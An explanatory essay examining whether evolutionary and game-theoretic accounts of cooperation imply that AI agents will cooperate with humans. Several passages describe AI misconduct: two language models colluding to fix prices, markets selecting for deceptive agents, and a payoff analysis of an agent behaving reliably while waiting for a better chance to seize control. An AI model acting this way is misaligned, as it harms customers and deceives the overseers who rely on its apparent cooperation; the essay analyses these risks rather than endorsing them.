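# Does the historical growth of cooperation extend to AI agents?

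## The argument from history and what it assumes

Cooperation has grown in scale over the history of life. Genes came to work together in cells, cells in bodies, and animals in colonies and societies. Humans went from foraging bands to states and a world market. Some writers see a trend in this record and expect it to extend to relations with AI agents, which are AI systems that act over many steps toward a goal with limited human direction. If they are right, less depends on alignment, which is how much an AI values human welfare for its own sake. An AI that cares nothing for people might still treat them well because it gains from dealing with them, as a shopkeeper gains from customers.

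AI agents at the end of 2026 already do much of what one person would once have hired another to do. They write code, prove theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove, and find security flaws better than people can. Rozenshtein and Wright (2026), a legal scholar and a journalist, discussed these abilities in June in the podcast conversation *Scaling Laws*. Some agents also spend money. In *The God We Deserve*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, host Nathan Labenz describes giving his agents payment cards with low limits and a restricted list of merchants. Agents also deal with other agents as buyers, sellers and teammates.

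Set out in steps, the argument from history runs as follows.

1. Over biological and human history, cooperation has spread to larger and larger groups.
2. It spread because repeated positive-sum dealings reward those who cooperate.
3. The same conditions will hold for AI agents.
4. So AI agents will tend to cooperate too.

Few people who find history encouraging assert all four lines. Most defend the claims about the past but are vaguer, or more guarded, about whether the same conditions will hold for machines. The difficulty lies in this comparison with machines, because biologists and historians could establish everything about the past without showing whether AI agents resemble the cells, traders and states they study.

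### Why gains on offer are not enough

A positive-sum interaction can leave all parties better off than they would be without it, while in a zero-sum interaction one side's gain is the other's loss. The lecture *Technology and Interdependence* (Wright, 2003) uses shopping and doubles tennis as examples. A shopper prefers the goods to the money and the seller prefers the money to the goods, so both are satisfied with the exchange. In doubles, partners win or lose together, but whatever they win, the opposing pair loses.

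A positive-sum interaction can still go badly. Suppose two farmers, A and B, can each help with the other's harvest. A farmer who helps loses 1, and the other gains 3. The first number in each cell is A's payoff, and the second is B's.

| | B helps | B does not help |
|---|---|---|
| **A helps** | 2, 2 | −1, 3 |
| **A does not help** | 3, −1 | 0, 0 |

If B helps, A gets 3 by staying at home and only 2 by helping. If B does not help, A gets 0 by staying at home and −1 by helping. A therefore does better by staying at home in either case, and so does B. Both stay at home and get 0, though each would have got 2 if both had helped. This is a prisoner's dilemma, a situation in which each side does better by defecting (here, withholding help) whatever the other does, yet both do better if both cooperate than if both defect.

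The farmers in the table meet once. The second step of the argument therefore relies heavily on the word "repeated". If the farmers expect to meet again next autumn, one who refuses to help now may not get help later.

### Wright's version, and what it does not promise

The best-known case for the historical claims is *Nonzero* (1999), by the journalist Robert Wright. He describes biological evolution and cultural evolution, which covers everything humans pass on other than through genes. He argues that an interplay of zero-sum and non-zero-sum dynamics has produced larger and more complex organisation in both. In the interview with The Cognitive Revolution, he cites the independent evolution of multicellular life on several occasions as evidence that this was more than luck. Among humans, new technology created more opportunities for worthwhile deals, and governments protected those deals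 from thieves and pirates.

The publicity for Wright's *Nonzero*, reproduced in *Game theory and human destiny* (Rule, 2008), describes today's interdependent global society as not quite inevitable but, in Wright's phrase, "so probable as to inspire wonder". This claim is only about interdependence, though, and people who depend on each other can also do each other more harm. Near the end of the book, Wright says that either good or evil could now prevail on a global scale, and that mass slaughter might end, reach record levels, or wipe out the species.

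*The God Test* (2026) applies the same way of thinking to AI, and Scialabba's (2026) review finds that its underlying argument is similar to that of *Nonzero*. Wright holds that AI is arriving just as humanity is forming a kind of global brain out of its markets and communications. He expects some form of global coordination to follow, either by deliberate and decentralised agreement or through crisis and seizure of power. The title refers to the tests that gods set in the Bible. In *Robert Wright sees an 'earthquake' coming from AI* (Lichtenberg, 2026), he says that salvation is available, but that people have to change their conduct to get it. He writes that a future "silicon god" could be "a good god or a bad god".

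Wright calls mostly for cooperation among humans, above all between the United States and China. In his conversation with Rozenshtein, he says the test will determine, among other things, whether people can build a superintelligence with which they have a win-win relationship. Bayesian Investor's *Book review* remarks that the book does not focus on what AIs will want.

Wright is gloomy where he does discuss the traits of AI systems. Companies compete for customers, and customers want an agent that will hide their weak position in a negotiation and be good at sensing who has power, not one that is honest with everybody. The market could therefore select for deceptive AIs even if nothing in the technology inclined them to deceive. Anyone who cites Wright to conclude that AI agents will tend to cooperate has to answer this argument, which is also evolutionary and supports the opposite conclusion.

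Some critics reject the trend itself. A review of *The God Test* in The New Republic dismisses the idea that evolution has a direction, because bacteria, worms and algae are still here, many simple creatures evolved recently, and many complex ones died out. These facts count against any general pressure toward complexity. They are weaker evidence against the narrower claim that the largest cooperating groups have grown, which can be true even if most organisms stay simple.

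### The argument from symbiosis

Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, also starts from evolution but emphasizes merger. In *What Is Intelligence?*, a public conversation with Bratton about Agüera y Arcas's 2025 book of the same name, he holds that symbiosis lies behind each of the major transitions, events in which formerly independent units became parts of a larger individual. He also holds that smaller mergers happen constantly. Termites, for example, can eat wood only because organisms in their gut digest it. He expects a symbiosis of humans and AI to be the next big step, and he calls the fear of replacement "dominance-hierarchy thinking", which he says suits monkeys fighting over mates but makes no sense between species. He says that older forms of life usually persist, and that bacteria even gained new places to live when more complex cells appeared.

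He concedes that the record also contains aggressive symbioses, die-offs and collapses. This is a bigger concession than he suggests, because the survival of bacteria in general is little evidence of how any particular population fared when a newcomer arrived, and humans are asking about a particular population, their own. Labenz draws nearly the opposite lesson from the same history. He notes that the animals found all over the world are the ones that spread and displaced others, and that humans drove their own closest relatives to extinction.

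Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues make a more specific case in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, an essay in *Noema*. They list three ways one species drives another extinct: competing with it for resources, hunting or over-consuming it, and altering its climate or habitat. They argue that none of these fits AI as it stands, because humans supply its energy, chips and networks, and it cannot maintain itself without them. A superintelligence, they reason, would presumably try to preserve people because it would see that it needs them, as people need oxygen-producing plants. They consider mutualism, in which each party is better off with the other than without it, far more likely than competition.

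The essay acknowledges an exception. If machines could mine, ship goods, build power plants, make chips, lay cables and handle all the logistics without human help, a superintelligent AI might decide that humans were superfluous. The essay calls this possibility remote because robotics advances more slowly than software and each step toward full automation gives people a chance to intervene. Its argument therefore supports expecting cooperation for as long as AI depends on humans. The comparison with plants is also less reassuring than it first seems, because people need plants but still decide which ones grow where.

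The newest evidence on this side comes from *Tapes Together Strong* (Jha, Cicala and colleagues, 2026), a simulation study on which both Agüera y Arcas and Richards worked. The simulation began with 16,384 short programs made of random bytes. Each instruction a program runs uses one unit of its energy, and a program reproduces by writing its own code over its partner's. It can also steal the partner's energy, though a fifth of what it takes disappears. A single encounter is a prisoner's dilemma like the farmers', because whatever its partner does, a program gains by stealing, but if both steal, both end up with less energy. Yet stealing became rare, even when the simulation paired programs at random and they could not remember earlier partners. Programs that stole drained the energy that the pair ran on, slowed down and often failed to copy themselves. Programs that did not steal built up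 reserves and ran faster.

This result shows how cooperation can arise without memory or reputation. But a "cooperative" program here is just one that does not steal. It still reproduces by overwriting its partner, and Jha and colleagues caution that cooperation in their sense does not mean harmlessness. They also found that when energy arrived unevenly, randomly mixed populations collapsed into simpler programs with less energy, while populations whose members met only their neighbours did not collapse.

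### Others who hold a version of the hope

In *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, which proposed a new research field, Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues (2020) report that biologists see in the history of life a steady build-up of ever larger cooperating groups. Their examples range from coalitions of genes to the societies of ants, termites and primates. They conclude that AI researchers should work out how to give machines the skills that cooperation requires, such as understanding others and making credible commitments. This programme makes sense only if cooperation does not develop on its own.

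*Attractor Basins, Pattern-Agency, and the Case for ASI Benevolence*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, presents a much more confident version of the argument. It treats cooperation as the state that complex systems settle into, and likens an AI that pursues one goal at everyone's expense to a cancer cell. Of the versions discussed here, it comes closest to asserting the full argument, and it rests mostly on that analogy. To its credit, it acknowledges that experiments in which more intelligent systems defect more would count against it.

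Economists and technologists have reached similar hopes without appealing to evolution. Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, sorts these hopes by what they rely on. The economics writer Noah Smith thinks well-paid human jobs may survive even if AI is better at every task, because the total amount of AI is limited. He allows an exception if it becomes profitable to turn the energy that feeds people into more computing. The economist Erik Brynjolfsson stresses that people keep their bargaining power if they remain indispensable. The computer scientist Yann LeCun expects AI to stay subservient because humans set its goals, and the economist Robin Hanson relies on a law that all parties accept. Mohseni sides instead with the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, who think the outcome depends on whether the AI cares about humans or their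 preferences.

### Better off than what?

Disputes about whether cooperation with AI would be good for people often depend on an unstated comparison. Mohseni distinguishes two points of comparison. The no-interaction baseline is how well a party would do if the other did not exist. The disagreement point is how well it would do if bargaining failed.

Suppose a freelance translator earns 3,000 a month from several small clients. A large firm offers her 4,000 for all her time. She accepts, and the small clients find someone else. A year later the firm wants new terms. If the talks fail, she will earn 1,000 a month while she rebuilds her business. Her no-interaction baseline is still 3,000, but her disagreement point is now 1,000. The firm can therefore offer her 2,000, and she does better to sign than to walk away. The arrangement is still peaceful and voluntary, but it is no longer a mutualism,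 because she earns less than she would have if the firm had never existed.

In the farmers' game, the disagreement point and the baseline are both 0, because the worst either farmer can do to the other is stay at home. If A can also burn B's barn, at a loss to B of 2, B's disagreement point falls to −2 while the baseline stays at 0. B might then accept a deal worth less than 0, which B would refuse without the threat. AI agents could therefore cooperate with humans, in the sense of making and keeping agreements, while humans ended up worse off than before AI.

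### Three questions and four conditions

"AI agents will tend to cooperate" leaves out with whom, and for whose benefit. There are three separate questions here:

- Will AIs cooperate with humans?
- Will AIs cooperate with each other?
- Is cooperation among AIs good for humans?

Answering yes to one of these questions does not settle the others. Wright told The Cognitive Revolution about a study in which researchers put two language models in charge of rival sellers, told them to maximise revenue and let them talk. The models settled into what amounted to a price-fixing scheme. He takes this as a sign that machines can recognise non-zero-sum situations, and expects them to collaborate in good and bad ways. The two sellers cooperated well, but their customers would have paid higher prices as a result. Dafoe and colleagues list exclusion and collusion among the possible downsides of making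 AI more cooperative.

The argument assumes that the conditions behind past cooperation will also hold for AI agents. Four of these conditions need testing. The parties dealt with each other repeatedly. They were close enough in power that none could simply take what it wanted. They depended on one another for things they could not easily get elsewhere. And no party could copy itself, so whoever made a promise remained a single party.

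## Why repeated dealings can make cooperation pay

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* quotes David Hume's eighteenth-century description of the farmers' problem. One man's corn is ripe today and his neighbour's will be ripe tomorrow. Neither expects gratitude, so neither helps, and both lose their harvests "for want of mutual confidence and security". Hume's farmers consider only one harvest. If they expected more, each could have more to gain by helping.

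### The arithmetic of meeting again

Let c be what a farmer loses by helping, b what the other farmer gains, and w the chance that another round follows this one. Suppose B helps every year until A refuses once, then never helps again.

If A always helps, A earns b − c in each round. The expected number of rounds is 1/(1 − w), so A can expect (b − c)/(1 − w) in all. If A refuses now, A collects b once and nothing afterwards. Helping pays if

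(b − c)/(1 − w) ≥ b, which simplifies to w ≥ c/b.

Delaying the refusal does not help A, because the comparison is the same in every later year. With b = 3 and c = 1, as in the farmers' table, the threshold is one third.

| Chance of another round (w) | Always helping is worth | Refusing now is worth |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2.5 | 3 |
| 1/3 | 3 | 3 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 3 |
| 0.9 | 20 | 3 |
| 0.99 | 200 | 3 |

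The number w can also stand for patience. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it makes little mathematical difference whether the next round is uncertain or the player cares less about it. A farmer who will certainly meet his neighbour again but cares little about next year is as likely to refuse to cooperate as one who is about to move away.

This is direct reciprocity, or helping those who have helped you. It works here because B notices the refusal, remembers it, and can still withhold something in return.

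### Axelrod's tournaments

The inequality assumes that A knows B's policy. Around 1980, the political scientist Robert Axelrod studied which strategies work when players don't know what their partners will do. He invited people to submit computer programs that would play the repeated prisoner's dilemma against one another. In each round, the players each scored 3 points if both cooperated and 1 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector scored 5 and the cooperator 0.

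Tit for tat, submitted by Anatol Rapoport, won the first tournament of 14 programs. It cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's last move. Axelrod published the results and held a second tournament with 63 programs, hiding the length of the matches so that nobody could plan around the last round. Tit for tat won again. Axelrod credited its success to never defecting first, retaliating and forgiving immediately, not trying to outscore its partner, and being easy to understand.

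Axelrod and the biologist William Hamilton applied the result to biology in *The Evolution of Cooperation* (1981). They showed that once everyone in a population plays tit for tat, no newcomer with a different strategy can do better, provided w is high enough. For the farmers the threshold is again one third. But they also showed that a population of constant defectors is stable at any w, since a lone cooperator has nobody to cooperate with. Cooperators can still spread if they arrive in a cluster. In the farmers' game with w = 0.9, two tit-for-tat players earn 20 each when they deal with each other, while a tit-for-tat player loses 1 to a defector and then stops helping. A cluster can therefore spread if its members have more than one in 21 of their dealings with each other.

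Luck may explain part of tit for tat's success. In *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025) got the surviving programs running again and replayed the tournament 25,000 times. Tit for tat won 63% of the replays. Most of the rest went to a program by Otto Borufsen, which behaves much like tit for tat but has ways of ending runs of mutual retaliation. The field was also friendly. Players cooperated in 75% of moves, and many entrants had read about the first tournament and written programs to cooperate with tit for tat.

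Tit for tat does worse when players make mistakes. When Knight and colleagues flipped 1% of moves at random, cooperation fell to 65% and Borufsen's program overtook tit for tat. One accidental defection between two tit-for-tat players sets off a string of retaliation, and over a long match with errors they do no better than by tossing coins. The farmers would each get 1 a year instead of 2. More forgiving versions avoid this. Under Molander's formula, given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the farmers could overlook up to two in three refusals without making refusal profitable.

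The replays also included a field of 272 strategies, which is more relevant to AI. Machine-learning methods had produced eleven of the top sixteen. These strategies cooperated with strong opponents and appear to have exploited weak ones. This is less comforting than Axelrod's picture, because optimising for payoff led to cooperation with opponents that could retaliate.

### What the folk theorem allows

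Game theorists call a set of strategies an equilibrium if no player can gain by changing strategy alone. According to the folk theorem, if the players in a repeated game are patient enough, an equilibrium can sustain almost any feasible pattern of payoffs that gives each player more than the worst the others can force on them. Fudenberg and Maskin (1986), in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*, proved a strong version in which the threats of punishment are believable. If a player deviates, the others punish them for long enough to wipe out the gain, and any player who fails to punish is punished in turn.

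This is partly good news for cooperation, because both farmers helping every year is an equilibrium. But neither ever helping is also an equilibrium, since A gains nothing by helping a neighbour who will never help back. There are also many lopsided equilibria in between. Suppose A helps every year and B helps in two years out of five, so that A averages 0.2 a year and B averages 2.6. If A stops helping whenever B falls below two in five, and B stops for good if A ever refuses, two patient farmers will each do better to keep this arrangement going. D'Arcangelo, Andreozzi and Faillo (2021), in *Human players manage to extort more than the mutual cooperation payoff*, note that in most of these equilibria one player gets more than the other.

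Threats widen the range of equilibria further. If A can repeat the threat to B's barn every year, B would lose 1 a year by working for A without getting help back, but 2 a year by refusing, so working for A becomes an equilibrium too. The arrangement could last for generations without a broken agreement, so an observer who counted only broken agreements would miss the coercion.

Repetition can also sustain cooperation at other people's expense, as with the two language models that fixed prices. Cartel pricing is a standard application of the repeated prisoner's dilemma.

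### Extortion, and when it fails

Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, found that a simple strategy can force an unfair split on a partner in this game. For decades most game theorists had assumed that none could. A player using such a strategy, called an extortioner, cooperates with a probability that depends only on what happened in the last round. With the right probabilities, her gain over mutual defection is a fixed multiple of her partner's, whatever the partner does.

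Take a multiple of three in the farmers' game. The formulas allow the following strategy for A:

- If both helped last year, help with probability 0.8.
- If only A helped, help with probability 0.5.
- If only B helped, help with probability 0.3.
- If neither helped, refuse.

B's best reply is to help every year. A then helps in six years out of ten and averages 2.4, while B averages 0.8. If both always helped, each would average 2. If B holds back in protest, both earn less, and A still earns three times as much as B. Press and Dyson also proved that a longer memory gives B no advantage. Protesting helps B only if A notices and softens her terms, which won't happen if she has fixed her strategy and stopped paying attention.

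Extortioners can spread only so far, because two of them playing each other get only the payoff from mutual defection. They are never the most common strategy in the evolutionary models of *The Evolution of Extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Games* (2012), though they can help cooperation get started among defectors. *From extortion to generosity, the evolution of zero-determinant strategies* (2013) finds that they succeed only in very small populations, and that selection in larger ones replaces them with generous strategies. However, *Evolutionary instability of Zero Determinant strategies demonstrates that winning isn't everything* (2012) finds that players who can recognise one another can persist while exploiting everyone else. AI agents that share a maker or a model might well be able to recognise one another.

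A partner who refuses to adapt can also defeat extortion. In *Outlearning extortioners*, Chen and Fu (2023) identified fixed strategies against which demanding a bigger share lowers the extortioner's own payoff, so her best reply is an even split. The outcome depends on which side adapts to the other. An AI system that applies one fixed policy to millions of customers, each of whom adjusts separately, is in the extortioner's position. A regulator or large buyer that refuses to adapt could make the system adapt instead.

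Experiments with people give mixed results. In *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma* (2016), Wang, Zhou and colleagues paired 256 students with programs that played either an extortionate or a generous strategy. Extortion earned more only when students played 500 rounds and knew they faced a machine, averaging 2.94 a round against 2.26 for generosity. Students who did not know they faced a machine punished the extortioner by cooperating less. Wang and colleagues suggest that people may be easier for a machine to exploit because they may expect less fairness from it. *Extortion strategies resist disciplining when higher competitiveness is rewarded with extra gain* reports that extortion holds up better when players earn a bonus for beating their partner.

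### Reputation among strangers

Many dealings are with someone new. Indirect reciprocity, or helping those who are known to help others, can still sustain cooperation if people hear how others have behaved. A farmer might never work beside the same neighbour twice but need help again next year. Refusing to help now saves him 1, but if next year's neighbour hears about it, he loses help worth 3. He does better to help if the chance that the neighbour hears is more than one third, which is again c/b.

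Reputation can sustain cooperation only if someone who refuses to cooperate can be identified later, somebody keeps a record of the refusal, and the record is accurate. All three conditions are unreliable for AI agents. A company can change a model's weights and keep its name, so that the record describes a system no longer in use. It can also drop a name with a bad record and start again under a new one, and one operator can run many false identities. Agents can produce glowing reviews of each other with almost no effort.

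Even an accurate record can leave room for exploitation. D'Arcangelo and colleagues ran a game in which the first player decides whether to trust the second, and the second decides whether to honour that trust. Players met a new stranger every round, and trusting paid if the second player honoured it more than one time in four. When first players saw only the second player's last move, no second player earned more than full cooperation would have paid. When first players saw how often the second player had cooperated so far, 34% of second players earned more than that if they chose round by round, and 59% did if they submitted a program in advance. They did so by building records just good enough to be trusted. An AI agent's average score on past tasks is a similar record, and it is a poor guide to how the agent behaves on the few tasks where it would gain most by cheating.

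### Does the condition hold for AI agents?

An agent that starts every session with no memory of the last one cannot retaliate, so a customer who cheats it on Monday can do it again on Tuesday. The operator can fix this by keeping a log and giving it to the agent. Deterring the agent from cheating the customer is harder. The customer remembers and leaves, but the loss falls on the operator and on later sessions, so it deters the agent only if the agent's goals extend past the end of the session. Jha and colleagues' simulated programs did stop stealing without any memory, but the thieves were draining energy that they needed themselves.

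Replacement has a similar effect. Suppose a yearly contract has a 90% chance of renewal but, if it is renewed, only a 30% chance that the same model will do the work. For that model, w is 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27, which is below one third. Human firms cope with staff leaving because the firm keeps its name, debts and customers. An AI company can do the same, but then the reciprocity is between the customer and the company. The model takes part only so far as it cares about the future of the company or of the model that replaces it.

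A known last round is a problem even for partners with good memories. If both farmers know that the tenth harvest is the last, neither has a reason to help in the tenth. Helping in the ninth then earns nothing in the tenth, so neither helps in the ninth, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier harvest. In practice, people tend to cooperate until the last few rounds. One explanation, which Fudenberg and Maskin discuss, is that a small doubt about whether the other player is fully rational can make it worthwhile to keep cooperating. AI agents often work on tasks with a fixed end and run on models with announced retirement dates. Whether they will keep cooperating as long as people do has to be tested, and better reasoning could make them stop sooner. Operators can at least withhold the end date, as Axelrod did.

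### A defection that ends the game

So far, the most anyone could gain by defecting was 3, and the threat of losing 20 easily outweighs that. But some defections leave the victim unable to respond. For example, a bookkeeper who has been honest for twenty years may empty the pension fund and disappear.

Let A be an AI agent and B the people it works with, with b = 3, c = 1 and w = 0.9. Lasting cooperation is worth 20 to A. Suppose A can try to seize something worth 100. If the attempt succeeds, B can no longer withhold anything that A needs. If it fails, B ends the relationship and A gets 0. The expected value of the attempt is 100 times its chance of success, so it is worth more to A than cooperation if that chance is above 20%.

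The threshold, the chance of success above which A does better to try for the prize than to cooperate, depends on the stakes. A prize of 1,000 lowers it to 2%. With the original prize, it rises to about 47% if A loses 50 by failing. An agent that expects its maker to replace it soon has less future cooperation to lose. If w is 0.5, cooperation is worth only 4, so the threshold for the original prize falls to 4%.

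AIs may be more patient than humans and face longer futures, since they do not age and can be stored and restarted. Patience favours cooperation when the prize for striking is a single lump, but not when it is a lasting source of income. At w = 0.99 lasting cooperation is worth 200, so a single prize of 100 would not tempt A even if success were certain. But control of something that yields 10 a round is worth 100 at w = 0.9 and 1,000 at w = 0.99. The value of cooperation also rises tenfold, so striking still pays if the chance of success is above 20%. Patience also gives A more reason to wait for a better chance. Suppose that A's chance of success is 10% today and will be 60% in ten rounds. With the lasting prize and w = 0.99, cooperating for good is worth 200 and striking now is worth 100, but cooperating for ten rounds and then striking is worth about 560. During those ten rounds A behaves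 exactly as a reliable partner would. It is also doubtful that AIs have long futures in the relevant sense if their makers retrain them every few months into systems with different goals.

A more practical reply is to keep any single defection small. *Evolutionary games on graphs* recommends dividing a one-off dilemma into many small ones with an uncertain end, so that tit for tat can work. Labenz's payment cards with low limits do roughly this, because an agent that steals can take only a little before it loses the card. The method fails when small permissions combine into a large one, as when an agent with access to a firm's email can reset the passwords to the firm's bank accounts.

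## How cooperation evolves in nature

Bacteria and plants cannot work out, as farmers can, that refusing to help today may hurt them next year, yet many of them cooperate. They do so because their ancestors that cooperated left more descendants than rivals that did not. Under many conditions, though, organisms that don't cooperate leave more descendants.

### Selection against helpers

Suppose the farmers' numbers stand for offspring, so that a helper has 1 fewer and the recipient has 3 more. Members of a large population meet once, in random pairs, and offspring inherit their parents' habit of helping or not. If everybody helps, each gains 2. If half of them help, a helper can expect to gain 0.5 and a non-helper 1.5. If only a quarter help, a helper can expect to lose 0.25 and a non-helper to gain 0.75. Non-helpers always do better by 1, so they make up more of each generation until no helpers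 remain. The average gain falls from 2 when everybody helps to 0 when nobody does. *Five Rules for the Evolution of Cooperation* (Nowak, 2006) points out that natural selection here steadily lowers the population's average fitness (reproductive success).

Nothing corrects this decline, because a trait spreads by outcompeting its rivals in the same population, whether or not the population prospers. The gains from cooperation therefore do little by themselves to explain why it evolves. According to *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality* (West, Fisher and colleagues, 2015), something must also direct the benefits back to the cooperator or its relatives. Nowak gives five mechanisms that can do this, each with a simple rule. In the table, b and c are again the benefit and the cost of helping.

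| Mechanism | Selection can favour helping if | With b = 3 and c = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Kin selection | relatedness > c/b | relatedness is above 1/3 |
| Direct reciprocity | chance of meeting again > c/b | the chance is above 1/3 |
| Indirect reciprocity | chance of knowing the other's reputation > c/b | the chance is above 1/3 |
| Network reciprocity | b/c > average number of neighbours | there are fewer than three neighbours |
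| Group selection | b/c > 1 + (largest group size ÷ number of groups) | the largest group size is less than twice the number of groups |

Direct and indirect reciprocity have the same thresholds that the farmers faced. Network reciprocity works because helpers who live side by side receive most of each other's help. For it to work, the benefit of help divided by what the helper gives up must be greater than the number of neighbours each individual has. On a square grid everyone has four neighbours, so the farmers' numbers would not be enough.

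In group selection, non-helpers reproduce faster than helpers within any mixed group, but groups of helpers grow faster and split in two sooner. In Nowak's model, another group dies out each time one splits. With the farmers' numbers and groups of at most 20 members, selection favours helping only when there are more than ten groups. This threshold assumes weak selection and rare splits, and Nowak notes that biologists have long argued about group selection.

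### Hamilton's rule

The rule for kin selection is Hamilton's rule, after the biologist who later worked with Axelrod. It is usually written

r × b > c,

where r is relatedness, the probability that helper and recipient share a gene through common descent. For full brothers r is 1/2, and for cousins it is 1/8.

Suppose an animal gives up one offspring so that its brother can raise three more. Then r × b is 1.5, which is more than the one offspring given up, so a gene for this kind of help spreads. If the recipient is a cousin, r × b is only 0.375, and the gene dies out. The cousin would have to raise more than eight extra offspring for the gene to spread. The same arithmetic is behind the biologist J. B. S. Haldane's remark that he would jump into a river to save "two brothers or eight cousins", although at exactly those numbers he would only break even.

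Kin selection can favor helping a brother who then moves away and is never seen again, because it requires neither memory nor repayment. The argument from history attributes the growth of cooperation to repeated dealings that benefit both sides, but some of the largest steps in the biological record came from kin selection instead.

### When groups become individuals

In 1995 the biologists John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry described the history of life as a few major transitions. Genes joined into genomes, an archaeon and a bacterium (two kinds of simple cell) formed the complex cell, and cells formed animals and plants. West and colleagues consider a transition complete when the members can no longer reproduce outside the group and have so little conflict that the group behaves like one organism. Many impressively cooperative groups do not meet both conditions.

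| Group | Members depend on the group to reproduce | Very little conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Animal body | yes | yes |
| Honeybee colony | yes | yes |
| Colony of *Melipona* bees | yes | no |
| Colony of social aphids | no | yes |
| Slime mould | no | no |
| Legumes and their root bacteria | no | no |
| Human society | no | no |

Bodies and insect colonies are unions of relatives. An animal's body begins as a single cell, so apart from new mutations all its cells carry the same genes. A skin cell leaves no descendants in the next generation, but the egg and sperm cells pass on the genes it would have passed on. Slime mould cells, by contrast, live separately and gather into one body only in harsh conditions, so different strains can end up together, and some cheat the others. West and colleagues report that bodies whose cells cannot live apart have evolved only where daughter cells stay together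 after dividing, never where separate cells gather.

Insect colonies with sterile workers began as families. If a queen mates with one male for life, her daughters are on average as closely related to their siblings as to their own offspring, with a relatedness of 1/2 to each. A daughter who can raise slightly more siblings than offspring therefore passes on more of her genes by staying to help. If every sibling had a different father, their relatedness would fall to 1/4, and she would have to raise twice as many siblings as offspring to pass on the same share of her genes. All the known transitions to colonies with permanently sterile workers started from lifelong monogamy or asexual reproduction. Some queens now mate with many males, but this evolved after the workers became sterile.

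Families still have conflicts that clones do not. A bee larva can benefit from becoming a queen rather than a worker because she would be more closely related to her own offspring (r = 1/2) than to a sister's. In *Melipona* colonies, 5% to 14% of individuals compete to become queens, which wastes much of that brood. Honeybees limit a related conflict by policing, in which workers destroy other workers' eggs.

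Biologists disagree about how much policing mattered. West and colleagues think it did little to start the transitions, because monogamy and cloning had already removed most of the conflict. Bourke (2023), in *Conflict and conflict resolution in the major transitions*, replies that early workers could probably still mate and replace the queen, and that permanent sterility could evolve only once this stopped being worthwhile. On either view, the members' interests had to coincide almost completely. West and colleagues add that a bigger benefit from cooperating can make helping worthwhile but cannot make up for lower relatedness, because the members would still disagree about who reproduces.

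Mitochondria, the parts of a complex cell that release energy from food, descend from a free-living bacterium that was unrelated to its host. Shared reproduction united the two. A symbiont (the partner that lives in or on a host) that passes only from a host to the host's offspring can multiply only if the host does, as with the *Buchnera* bacteria that live inside aphids. Symbionts that can jump to unrelated hosts have less to lose by harming their current one, and several lineages of bacteria changed from parasites into helpful partners as they lost the ability to jump.

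Cooperation also depends on whether the symbionts in one host are clones. If several strains share a host, each can benefit from the help the others give the host without helping itself. Most complex organisms inherit their mitochondria from only one parent, which stops two sets from competing in the same offspring.

A completed evolutionary transition is not necessarily good for the members of the new whole. *A New Classification Framework to Understand Evolutionary Transitions in Individuality* explains that natural selection then acts on the whole rather than on each part separately. For example, skin cells die by the million, and worker bees usually leave no offspring. Anyone who cites these transitions as a model for relations between humans and AI has to say what role humans would have.

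### Partners that stay separate

Most mutualistic partners never merge into a single organism. Legumes such as soybeans and peas house bacteria called rhizobia in nodules, which are small lumps on their roots. The rhizobia turn nitrogen from the air into a form the plant can use, and the plant feeds them in return. Converting nitrogen takes energy that the rhizobia could otherwise use to reproduce. Several strains usually share one plant, so a strain that converted no nitrogen could live off the others.

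In 2003 biologists tested what happens to rhizobia that stop supplying nitrogen to their host plant. They surrounded some soybean roots with a mixture of argon and oxygen that contained almost no nitrogen, which cut the rhizobia's nitrogen fixation to about 1% of normal. They did this to whole plants, to half of a plant's roots, and to single nodules, with the rest in ordinary air for comparison. The rhizobia that nearly stopped fixing nitrogen left about half as many descendants as the others. Reduced oxygen probably explains the difference, because within two days their nodules let less of it in. A shortage of nitrogen for the rhizobia themselves is an unlikely explanation, because the biologists calculated that even 1% of normal fixation was enough for them to quadruple in number during the ten-day test on single nodules.

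A sanction is a loss that one partner imposes on another that does not cooperate. Plants and animals both impose sanctions. For example, squid that carry luminous bacteria get rid of any bacteria that do not glow. Some species also rely on partner choice, which means picking better partners to begin with, but legumes cannot reliably recognise uncooperative root bacteria (rhizobia) and keep them out.

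Mohseni observes that sanctions and partner choice both need leverage. Leverage is the ability to withhold something the other party needs, or to harm it. The soybean has leverage over its rhizobia because it controls their oxygen supply. Kiers (2006) set the rhizobia's nitrogen output at several levels between 1% and 100% and found that the less they supplied, the worse they did. The sanctions were harsher when the plants also had nitrate, another source of nitrogen, so a plant seems to punish low output more severely when it needs its rhizobia less.

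Sanctions do not eliminate cheating. Strains that supply little or no nitrogen are common in some soils. One possible reason is that two strains can share a nodule, so a strain that supplies little or no nitrogen benefits from the oxygen the nodule receives because of the other strain.

### When one partner stops needing the other

*Mutualisms in a changing world (2010)* describes three ways a mutualism can end: one partner may begin to exploit the other, switch to a new partner, or give up the partnership and live without it. Mohseni, citing the biologists Sachs and Simms (2006), notes that mutualisms often break down when one partner no longer needs the other.

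Kiers and van der Heijden (2006), in *Mutualistic Stability in the Arbuscular Mycorrhizal Symbiosis*, report that plants and soil fungi have cooperated for 450 million years and that most land plants still take part. *Symbiont switching and alternative resource acquisition strategies drive mutualism breakdown* counts about 25 separate occasions on which seed plants abandoned this partnership completely, which is few for one so old and widespread. The break lasted only where the plants had other root partners or another way of getting nutrients.

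Even mitochondria can be lost. *Monocercomonoides*, a single-celled organism that lives in the low-oxygen guts of animals, had ancestors with mitochondria. *The curious case of vanishing mitochondria*, by the team that studied the organism's genome, reports that a search for mitochondrial proteins found none. *Genomics of Preaxostyla Flagellates Illuminates the Path Towards the Loss of Mitochondria* confirms the same loss in two related species and dates it to about 100 million years ago.

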